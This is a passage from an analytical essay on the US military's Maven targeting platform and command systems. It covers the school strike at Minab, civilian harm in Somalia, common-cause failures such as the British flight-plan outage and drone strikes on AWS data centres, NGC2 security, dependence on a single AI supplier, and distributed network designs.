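The critics think Maven passed on one bad record so quickly and smoothly that people stopped questioning it. Just Security says AI may have "laundered" the old label, making it look like the result of fresh analysis. Officials' statements that some staff relied too heavily on Maven support this view, as do the expectations about old data.

But the label was wrong before Maven existed, and older programs would have taken it from the same database. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Going back to eight or nine separate programs would probably not have corrected the record. The slower staff work might have saved the school by luck, because there would have been fewer targets on the first day.

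On this reading, a better remedy is a barrier inside the platform. Before a fixed site could join the strike list, an analyst who had not seen its label would look at a recent image and a public map and write down what the building appeared to be. Maven would block the target if the answer did not match the label. Children were visible in the yard two months before the strike, so this check would probably have prevented it.

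### Too little fusion

Defenders of fusion cite the analyst's 2019 note. It is their best evidence because correcting the error would have required no new satellite, spy or analyst.

A connection might still not have been enough. Accounts differ on how clear the analyst was. The Los Angeles Times describes remarks about changes at the site, while the New York Times reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school. A remark about a new wall is easy to overlook. Commanders in a hurry might have dismissed even a clear note, as they reportedly dismissed the warnings about old data.

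The change most likely to have worked is therefore a link that also suspends the target. If a note disputed what a building was, Maven would keep the building off every strike list until a named analyst resolved the question. This would probably have saved the school if the note was as clear as the New York Times reported.

### Poor upkeep and too much haste

The argument that people neglected the records and rushed the checks explains more of the sequence than either view about architecture. It accounts for the repeated reviews that changed nothing, the decision to leave fixed sites until last, the dismissed warnings and the missing civilian-harm review. Existing doctrine addressed much of this. According to Just Security, it requires current data on targets and does not allow officers to simply accept a classification from a database. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show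 Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) adds that American forces had improved their safeguards in recent years, for example by drawing on several intelligence sources, but that the strike suggests those safeguards had broken down.

On this reading, the remedy is a rule that nobody may strike a fixed site whose record is old until an analyst has checked its current use, even on the first day of a war. The extra work might have been manageable. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets had old records and each check took half an hour, the checks would have taken 200 hours of work, or ten hours for 20 analysts. Commanders who could not spare the analysts could have postponed strikes on the unchecked sites. Buildings don't move, but the equipment and people inside them may, so a delay would have been some military disadvantage.

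New pictures alone might not have been enough to catch the error. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019, after the painted walls and football pitch had appeared. If that is right, even the old images showed signs of a school that the label did not reflect. The analyst would have needed to check what the building was used for, not only whether it was still standing.

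Poor upkeep and haste are therefore the most likely main causes, though the missing link deprived the military of a good chance to correct the mistake. Excessive fusion is the weakest explanation for the wrong label, but it may help explain why so few people questioned the label and how the staff could prepare so many targets so fast. The Pentagon's report could change this assessment, especially if it shows that Maven dropped the warnings about old data. Whichever explanation is right, the remedy most likely to have worked is a check that stops a target by default, because people in a hurry can easily ignore extra information on the screen.

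### Maven in Somalia

One strike can't show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, looks for a pattern in Somalia. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces there, in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it.

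Nobody outside the military can tell how much of this change Maven caused, because the number of strikes it assisted is classified. Any comparison of the years before and after December 2017 therefore mixes strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't.

The war also changed in March 2017, when the Trump administration loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. More strikes can cause more harm even if each one is safer. For example, if one strike in ten harms civilians, 20 strikes will harm civilians twice. If software cuts the rate to one in 15 but the military carries out 60 strikes, civilians will be harmed four times.

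The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared American actions since 2007, 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm and an estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths. With only about five alleged incidents a year, a few disputed cases could change the result of a comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, so differences in method between the two organisations could look like a change in harm. It has also become harder to tell which country's forces carried out a strike.

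The military's own figures are far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. The command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 alone listed seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes it had assisted and compare them with unassisted strikes in the same months, in similar places and under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the harder cases. Airwars' analysis is therefore good reason to doubt any claim that AI has already made American strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that AI made them more dangerous.

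Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven's part is known. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected this account and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but a vehicle detector can't identify the people inside.

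## Whether one attack, fault or supplier can stop the whole system

Maven was working normally when it listed the school at Minab as a naval facility. Critics of fusion also worry that the platform could stop working, because staffs who do all their work on one system would lose all their tools at once. An enemy could bomb the building that houses the computers, a programming mistake could crash them, or a supplier could withdraw. The usual protection is a backup, but it is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the original.

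### How much a second site helps

Suppose each of two computing sites is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But suppose that, as with the three servers described earlier, a tenth of each site's failures have a common cause. Let *p* be the share of time that one site is down, and β the share of that time due to a common cause. Both sites are then down for

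βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11 percent

of the time. That is about nine and a half hours a year, nearly all of it from the common cause.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no site working | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two sites, unrelated failures | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two sites, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| Three sites, a tenth shared by all | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
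| Two sites, a twentieth shared | 0.06% | 5.2 hours |

Halving the shared failures therefore saves much more time than building a third site. Engineers call this formula the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading this work and date its first guideline to 1975. The model's weak point is β, which engineers often have to estimate from a checklist of design and working practices.

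Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. In their account, for several parts to fail together there must be both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that lets the cause affect them all. Designers can therefore remove the flaw or stop it from reaching the spare. Stopping it from reaching the spare is often more practical, because nobody knows where all the flaws are.

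### A flight plan that stopped both computers

Britain's air traffic control system had a flaw of this kind. On 28 August 2023 the software that prepares flight plans for controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for Britain's aviation regulator, found that the airline's plan did not name the exit point, so the software looked for the next point on the route that the plan did name. It matched the code DVL, which stood for Deauville in France on the detailed route but for Devil's Lake in North Dakota in the airline's plan. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

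The software then shut itself down, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have helped in a fire, but they ran the same software and so failed in the same way.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since October 2018 without anyone seeing the fault, according to NATS (2023), the company that runs it. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only faults that occur more often than about once every 20 months.

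Staff could still type in plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with roughly 800 for the software. Controllers limited the number of flights to keep them safe. Engineers kept restarting the system, but each time another computer resent the same plan, which was still first in the queue. They waited more than four hours to call the manufacturer, which then found the answer in about 30 minutes. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

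A backup with different software might have kept working. NATS has such backups for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but says that developing and checking them is expensive. Separately written programs can also share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed. A cheaper remedy would have been to keep the message that had just stopped the main computer from reaching the backup. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that its designers should have done this. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one flight plan was faulty or many, and that skipping a plan could be dangerous.

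Shutting down was the safe choice because NATS could keep aircraft on the ground. An air defence headquarters can't delay enemy aircraft, so the designers of its system might reasonably prefer one that sets aside a doubtful track and keeps working. British military flights were largely unaffected that day, partly because military controllers didn't rely on the failed software for information about them.

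Keeping enough people to do the work by hand is also expensive. NATS estimated that replacing 80 percent of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The CAA panel agreed that this was not worthwhile. A headquarters that uses Maven to cut its targeting staff would face a similar cost if it wanted to keep a full manual backup.

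### Drones against data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to companies and governments. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one has a fire or a power cut. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That distance protects the other zones from a fire in one, but not from an enemy with many drones.

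Drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and one exploded close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notices from those days. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally when the first UAE zone lost power on 1 March. After a second zone failed less than a day later, many attempts to save or retrieve data failed. The third zone was still running, but customers could not start new servers there, and the console they would have used to manage a move was also disrupted.

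*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages at three large banks, several payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services could withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By then AWS also listed the third UAE zone as affected, although it had worked normally in early March. StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* still carried the UAE notice in October.

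| Where a customer kept its data | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only in the worst-hit UAE zone | AWS could not recover it |
| Across several UAE zones | Severe disruption in March, with recovery still under way in September |
| Only in Bahrain, in one zone or several | AWS could not recover it |
| With a usable copy in another region | The customer could restart there |

Christian concludes that the strikes defeated the standard backup plan, in which zones in one region cover for each other. *Cloud to ground*, published by an Australian think tank in The Strategist on 10 March 2026, argues instead that the systems that kept running were the best distributed, not the most heavily protected, and that a single national data centre would have gone offline completely. Both are right, but about different customers, because spreading data across regions usually worked and spreading it only across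 zones in one region did not. The Australian article also suggested that Iran might have failed to cause lasting disruption, but the losses announced in September disproved this.

Customers of AWS's Bahrain region also had some luck with the timing. After the first zone was damaged in March, AWS advised them to move, and most did so before the second failed in April. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same day, only customers who already had copies elsewhere would have been safe.

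Splitting a service across zones protects it well against accidents, because accidents rarely strike two zones at once. If each of three zones is down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, a service that needs two of them is down about 0.03 percent of the time. But if an enemy has a 50 percent chance of knocking out each zone, the service also has a 50 percent chance of failing, which makes it no safer than a service at a single site.

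Christian notes that some government agencies, banks and hospitals had to wait for repairs instead of moving their data abroad, because the law requires them to keep it in the country. Armed forces have a similar problem, because they can move secret data only to sites cleared to hold it. Bahrain's government was especially exposed. Company statements cited by DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* suggest that it had moved about 85 percent of its data to the country's AWS region since 2019. AWS's notices don't identify the customers who lost data.

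It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any American military computing, and AWS did not answer directly when asked. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the damaged sites might have held contractors' data.

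The damage stayed local. AP contrasts it with earlier software faults at AWS, which caused outages around the world. Placing data centres far apart protects against drones but not against a bad update that every region installs, so a military needs to separate both the sites and, to some extent, their software. Reuters reports that the UAE may disperse the buildings of a planned AI data-centre project, put some underground and strengthen them against blasts.

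### Access to everything

An attacker who can log in can do harm without destroying anything. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a US Army chief technology officer, wrote an internal memo that called an early version of NGC2, the Army's battlefield communication system, a "very high risk". According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, the memo found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the platform kept no record of what users did. The platform also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security, and some of these had serious weaknesses. Chiulli feared that an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

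A shared platform makes poor access control more dangerous. Suppose a soldier needs four of 40 applications. If each application has its own login, someone who steals the soldier's passwords gets into four. On a platform like the early NGC2, the thief gets into all 40. NGC2's missing activity record also weakens the argument that fusion makes mistakes easier to trace, because developers have to build a log before a shared platform can record everything that happens on it in one place.

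Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that its developers had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but the memo covered all of NGC2, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army had resolved the problems by early October. These replies are plausible, since the Army reviews prototypes to find faults before it relies on them.

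By August 2026 NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials said every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before use, and that scanning continues afterwards. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically cut it off from the rest while staff investigated. Isolating an application in this way can keep a problem from spreading to the others.

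But automatic isolation can itself cause outages. If the monitor wrongly isolated each of 40 applications on one day in 200, and these mistakes were unrelated, at least one application would be unavailable on 18 percent of days. Soldiers could usually work around the loss of one application, but would find it much harder if the monitor isolated the data layer, on which all the applications depend. The public evidence of improvement comes mostly from the Army and its suppliers, and doesn't show how well NGC2 would withstand a skilled attacker.

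The Army has nevertheless decided to expand NGC2. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an official argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than moving too fast. III Armored Corps is the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under a new process for equipping units, according to Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, which summarises an August 2026 audit. The auditors found no detailed schedule showing when each unit would be equipped, and no estimate of the total cost.

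The slow rollout has the unintended benefit that a fault in NGC2 can't stop the whole Army while some divisions still use older systems. Once every division has switched, the Army will have this protection only if it keeps an alternative and practises using it.

### Losing a supplier

The Pentagon lost access to a model through a contract dispute. According to CSIS, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude while the two were renegotiating a July 2025 agreement. It also wanted to remove limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court,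 with mixed results by about mid-2026.

American forces were reportedly using Claude, then Maven's only language model, in the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke of being "single-threaded on one vendor" to explain why he could not simply turn on another company's model. Secret networks have strict protections, and connecting a model to them takes a lot of work. Michael promised that the department would never again depend on a single model.

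SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology on classified networks. By about mid-2026 it was still unclear which of their models, if any, Maven would use. Palantir says its software can work with many models. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products were still integrated with Anthropic's models but would probably add others.

Maven's users can build their own assistants and automated functions on its language model. If that model were replaced, staff would need to test each function again before relying on it, because instructions that make one model list every damaged vehicle may lead another to leave some out. This testing may be harder than connecting the new model.

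Losing Claude would not have stopped Maven altogether, because the map, the data feeds and the vision models that detect vehicles are separate from Claude. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster. If that is right, a sudden loss might have cut the pace to a fifth, provided the command still had enough people to work the older way. The six-month deadline also gave the Pentagon time to prepare, whereas the British flight-plan software stopped without warning. A supplier that went bankrupt or had to shut down after a cyberattack might give much less notice.

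Contracts with several model companies protect a military against a dispute with one of them, though their models may make the same errors. The companies may also share a data centre. According to Kahn, Claude runs on AWS. If a second model ran at the same AWS site, one drone strike could disable both. A military therefore needs to know whose computers and networks each supplier uses before counting them as independent.

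Palantir, which integrates Maven, would be harder to replace than the model because a new company would have to rebuild many of the connections between the system's data feeds, displays and approval steps. The Army has kept more options open for NGC2 by giving prototype agreements to both Anduril and Lockheed Martin in August 2025. MeriTalk reports that officials see having several suppliers as a way to reconsider technology choices later. A second supplier would be useful as a backup only if soldiers could start using its product soon after the first one failed.

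### When the link fails but the centre survives

If an enemy jams one brigade's radios by drowning out their signals with noise, that brigade loses the service, but the data centre keeps running and other brigades can still use it. If the enemy destroys the only data centre, every brigade loses the service, however good its radios are.

The remedies also differ. Suppose a data centre works 99 percent of the time and a jammed brigade can reach it 70 percent of the time. If these failures are unrelated, the brigade has the service 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69 percent, of the time. Adding a second, independent centre would raise that only to 70 percent, because the brigade would still have no radio link 30 percent of the time. If the brigade instead had its own copy of the software as a backup, and that copy worked 95 percent of the time and failed for unrelated reasons, it would have some service,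 from the copy or the centre, more than 98 percent of the time.

Long-distance cables are also vulnerable. Gorman told DefenseScoop that the number of data centres has grown quickly but the variety of international cable routes has not. If attacks damaged those routes as well as data centres, shifting work from a damaged region to a healthy one could be hard. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, and Kahn reports that they carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

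Putting the computers somewhere safer can therefore make the link to them more vulnerable. Sensitive American data kept in the United States was out of reach of Iran's drones, but forces in the Gulf could use it only over a very long connection. A data centre close to the fighting needs a shorter link but is easier to bomb.

During the Army's desert test in 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of NGC2 because of poor connections. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets, according to Axios. A whiteboard is a slow backup, but it needs no battery, radio or software, so very few of the problems that disable a tablet would also disable a whiteboard.

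A backup's information starts to age when the link drops. The British system stored four hours of flight data, but NATS told the review panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours however much data was stored, because staff could not type in changes fast enough. Data about a war ages at very different rates. A company of soldiers that lost its link could probably rely on a stored map of bridges for days, unless the bridges were being bombed, but the last known position of a mobile missile launcher might be useless within ten minutes.

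## Distributed designs and how they have performed

A battalion with its own maps and software can keep working when it loses its link to headquarters. Designers can distribute the data, the AI models, the communications network or the authority to decide, and distributing each one guards against a different failure. Proposals for "distributed" command often distribute only one or two of these.

| Part distributed | Proposals | Protects against | Does not protect against |
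|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Mesh networks, in which every station passes messages on | Loss of a station or link | False messages, which still arrive |
| Data | Federated catalogues, data meshes | Loss of a single data store | Copies that disagree |
| Models | Edge computing, federated learning | Loss of the link to a data centre | A flaw in every copy |
| Authority | Mission command, mosaic warfare | Loss of a headquarters | Units that get in each other's way |

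### Paul Baran's mesh

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, studied how several hundred communication stations could stay in touch after an enemy attack. In a star-shaped network every message passes through the centre, so an enemy can disable the network by destroying one station. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, proposed a mesh in which each station has links to several neighbours. The stations send messages in standard blocks of about 1,000 bits, each with an address, and use recent traffic to choose the next link for each block. If a link fails, the stations send the next block another way without needing a central computer to plan the route. The internet works on much the same principle.

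Baran tested the idea in simulations of 324 stations on a square grid. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and could still reach the largest remaining group. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links. With about three times that many, very heavy attacks cut off almost no stations beyond those they destroyed, and further links added little. Even links that were out of order half the time did little harm as long as the stations worked.

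Much of the network's resilience came from flexible routing. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three fixed, separate routes, even slightly unreliable parts caused a marked loss of communication, because a fixed route fails if any relay on it fails. If a route has ten relays, each with an 80 percent chance of surviving, the whole route has only an 11 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one of three such routes survives is only 29 percent.

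An attacker also needs many weapons to split a mesh. Baran calculated that if each weapon worked half the time, an enemy would need 288 of them, or nine per link, for a better than 90 percent chance of splitting a network by cutting 32 links.

But the simulated network degraded gracefully only up to a certain level of attack. Beyond that it broke up quickly, much as the random forest described earlier suddenly becomes able to burn from end to end. Baran wanted the connectivity that a forester tries to prevent, because it lets messages cross the network. It would also let malicious software spread, and a mesh delivers a false report as reliably as a true one.

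### Data in many places

A federated catalogue leaves each record with its owner. When the owner corrects a record, everyone who requests it afterwards gets the corrected version. But if the owner's computers are down, users can see only that the data exists.

A data mesh spreads data across many computers. The US Army's NGC2 has one in which any vehicle, command post or even soldier can be a node, according to its main contractor, Anduril (ASDNews, 2026). *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025) describes a radar that joined the mesh through a rugged computer placed beside it. The computer translates the radar's readings into NGC2's format and shares them directly with artillery, intelligence and air-defence teams, even when the connection to the cloud is poor. Previously the readings passed through several older systems, each of which added delay and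 risk.

The nodes still need common formats and a common way to find things. The Army at first had two teams build NGC2 separately, one led by Anduril in the 4th Infantry Division and the other by Lockheed Martin in the 25th. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), both divisions will now use one data layer, with software from Anduril, Palantir and Raft. This should make it easier for the divisions to share data, but a bug in the shared software could affect both.

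### Small models and federated learning

Edge computing puts the model on the unit's own equipment. An Army official told DefenseScoop that units can't rely on the cloud for everything because it won't be available. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* describes a field test in which the company Royce GEO ran a slimmed-down recognition model on laptops. One person can carry the laptop, battery and Starlink satellite terminal, whereas an older antenna alone weighed 160 pounds and took three people to carry. The laptop can find a tank in an image without a distant data centre, but it still needs the satellite link to download new images.

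Federated learning addresses a different problem, which is that units may be unable to send their training data to a central office because it is secret or too large. Each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. The office averages them,

new weights = Σ (nₖ / N) × weights from unit *k*,

where *nₖ* is the number of examples that unit *k* has and *N* is the total. It then sends the new model to everyone, and the cycle repeats. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, proposes this as a secure way for armed forces to develop their own large models together, because commercial ones do not fit military needs well.

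The raw images stay where they are, so there is no central store of them for an enemy to steal. But the model's weights still have to be sent in each round. A vision model with 50 million weights is about 200 megabytes, which would take nearly half an hour to send over a one-megabit-per-second radio link.

The averaging also favours the majority. An Arctic brigade with 5 percent of the images has 5 percent of the influence on the new model. If the office guards against a hacked unit by using the median instead of the average, it may discard the Arctic brigade's contribution, because an update trained on snow can differ from the mostly desert-trained updates as much as a sabotaged one would. Federated learning also does not improve poor data. In one of Vasankari's own studies, a sonar model failed because the sensor data was bad.

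### Who may act when headquarters is silent

Mission command distributes authority. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, trace its recent revival to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up with events. They stress that it depends on education and shared experience. When the radio is dead, a lieutenant who has worked through the same exercises as the general can guess what the general would want. They think soldiers might eventually convey their intent to software in the same way, but only if the software has learned the same reference points.

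In mosaic warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, commanders would combine many small, fairly cheap units for each task and replace any they lost. Software would suggest which sensor, aircraft and weapon to put together. This protects a force against the loss of a few scarce, expensive systems. But the software needs an up-to-date list of available units, so a force that distributes its weapons this way depends more heavily on shared data.

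Ordinary mission command has a milder version of this dependence. Two captains acting on their own initiative may reach conflicting conclusions if neither can see what the other is doing. A shared map helps them cover each other's gaps without waiting for orders.

Leaders may not delegate even when they have the technology to do so. Chinese military writings on information technology favour pushing authority down to the lowest levels, according to Kevin Pollpeter of the research organisation CNA, but he told Breaking Defense that it was debatable whether this would happen in practice. Official Chinese self-criticism includes the complaint that junior officers cope badly with uncertainty.

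### Jack Watling's three networks

The most complete design comes from Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence think tank. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (2023), he argues that no single network can meet all of an army's needs. Soldiers in contact with the enemy need small amounts of data and have little battery power to spare. Artillery needs targets within seconds. A general's staff needs a lot of information but can usually wait for it.

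| Network | Purpose | Acceptable delay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile ad hoc network | Lets nearby units share positions and sightings | Medium | Short |
| "Kill web" | Sends targets to a fire-control headquarters and orders to weapons | Low | Medium |
| "Combat cloud" | Stores orders, plans and reports for people to collect by satellite | High | Long |

In a mobile ad hoc network, every radio is also a relay, as in Baran's mesh. A sighting report needs only a location, an object type and a time, so the messages can be tiny. The kill web sends urgent data by whichever route is fastest at that moment, perhaps through a passing helicopter. The combat cloud suits users who connect only occasionally. In Watling's example, four supply trucks briefly connect by satellite, collect their orders, and disconnect before leaving their hiding place. The three networks stay separate but use common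 data standards, so sightings can pass between them.

Watling expects an enemy to disrupt some links all the time but rarely to jam all of them, because the powerful transmitters this requires are easy to find and attack. Some units will also switch off their radios to hide. He therefore wants a network that degrades gracefully and predictably. If a company loses its satellite link, its soldiers can still see one another on the map, and their reports wait until a connection returns.

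Such a system has to measure its own delays and adjust its priorities accordingly. It also has to show users when their picture is out of date. Otherwise, a commander may not learn that a link has failed until the enemy appears somewhere unexpected.

Spreading out a headquarters can create new single points of failure. Staff 20 kilometres apart depend entirely on the network, whereas staff in neighbouring tents can run a cable between them or walk across and talk. Watling's design is a proposal based on experiments and exercises, and he does not report a test of all three networks together.

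### Combining estimates without a centre

Units that exchange estimates directly can easily count the same evidence twice, as the two observation posts did in the earlier example. With more units, the repetition is harder to spot. A patrol's sighting of a missile launcher may pass through a drone team and an artillery battery, then return to the patrol from a new sender with the launcher's position slightly changed. A central system can collect the raw sightings and count each one once, but in a mesh no node has a record of the report's whole route.

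Labelling every estimate with the sightings behind it would prevent this, but the labels grow with each merger, and radios with little capacity have to carry them. Covariance intersection, the cautious method mentioned earlier, needs no labels. If two estimates *a* and *b* have variances *A* and *B* (or covariance matrices, if they have more than one dimension), the combined variance *P* and estimate *x* are

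P⁻¹ = wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹

x = P[wA⁻¹a + (1 − w)B⁻¹b],

where *w* is between 0 and 1. The software usually chooses the *w* that makes *P* smallest. Ordinary fusion adds A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full, which is correct only if the errors are independent, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them.

For two estimates with errors of 100 metres, the variances *A* and *B* are both 10,000. Ordinary fusion gives P⁻¹ = 2/10,000, so *P* is 5,000 and the reported error is 71 metres. Covariance intersection gives P⁻¹ = 1/10,000 for any *w*, so the reported error stays at 100 metres. The actual variance of the average is 10,000(1 + r)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the two errors.

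| Correlation | Actual error | Ordinary fusion reports | Covariance intersection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 71 m | 71 m | 100 m |
| 0.5 | 87 m | 71 m | 100 m |
| 1 (same source) | 100 m | 71 m | 100 m |

Covariance intersection is therefore safe when both estimates come from one sighting, but it discards useful information when they come from separate sightings. A battery that could have fired with an uncertainty of 71 metres may wait for another drone because its screen shows 100. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this gap to not knowing the correlation between the estimates, so the correlation is worth measuring.

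The method is less wasteful when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose one post knows a vehicle's east–west position to within 20 metres but its north–south position only to within 200, and another post has the reverse. Covariance intersection with *w* = 0.5 gives an error of about 28 metres in both directions, compared with 20 for ordinary fusion.

Software can also report a smaller uncertainty if it knows that part of each error is independent. If half of each variance in the 100-metre example comes from the unit's own instrument and only the other half might be shared, a variant called split covariance intersection reports 87 metres. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to errors with known shared components, such as the unpredictable movements of an object that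 every unit is tracking.

None of these methods can reveal a bias that the units share, such as the faulty map in the earlier example.

### NGC2 under jamming

The US Army has tested parts of a distributed design in the field. At an exercise in November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division had six command nodes with their own edge computing. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, described the aim as "transport diversity", meaning several ways to move the same data. The system now uses private 5G, satellites and ground radio links.

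The hardest published test of these links was Ivy Mass, a division exercise in Colorado in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the opposing side had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams. Because GPS jamming is restricted inside the United States, other devices imitated it. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes another device, which engineers fitted into the cables of key vehicles to imitate the loss of satellite and mobile-phone links.

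The network was good at finding new routes in an exercise at Fort Carson. According to the Army's account, relayed in Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, the system kept "healing" itself, and testers had to disable some of its features to put it under real stress. Baran predicted this behaviour, but the account comes from an organisation that wants the programme to succeed.

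Partial jamming at Ivy Mass caused more trouble than complete jamming. When a link went dead, soldiers suspected the enemy, switched on their sensing equipment and looked for a way round, but when it only slowed down, they assumed their own equipment was faulty and wasted time trying to fix it. A link that loses half its packets needs about twice as many transmissions to deliver a message, which looks much like an ordinary bad connection. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said leaving soldiers unsure of the cause was more useful to him than shutting the system down. His experience supports Watling's demand that a system show its users when it is degraded. The Army says algorithms under development for NGC2 will help users tell jamming from a fault.

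Practice seems to have made soldiers more alert. According to Feeney, reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. The number also rose because there was much more interference to report, so it is weak evidence of how well the network performed.

The division also broke up its headquarters. A year earlier it had fought from three large command posts, mainly because its satellite dishes were there. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* describes small nodes scattered over miles of scrubland, with staff planning by chat, voice and shared drawings. If the enemy destroyed one node, the others would route their messages around it. Major Dave Hickox's node now depended completely on the network to pass targets to the division's fire-coordination centre. He could not see the centre and did not know exactly where it was, an idea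 he said would have horrified him eight months earlier.

Hickox needed about 30 minutes to set up his node or take it down. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told DefenseScoop that moving at this speed is not much help against drones that can find and hit a target within seconds. The exercise barely tested that danger. DefenseScoop's reporter saw one drone in two days, and nobody at the dozen or so nodes and units visited reported having their own defences against drones.

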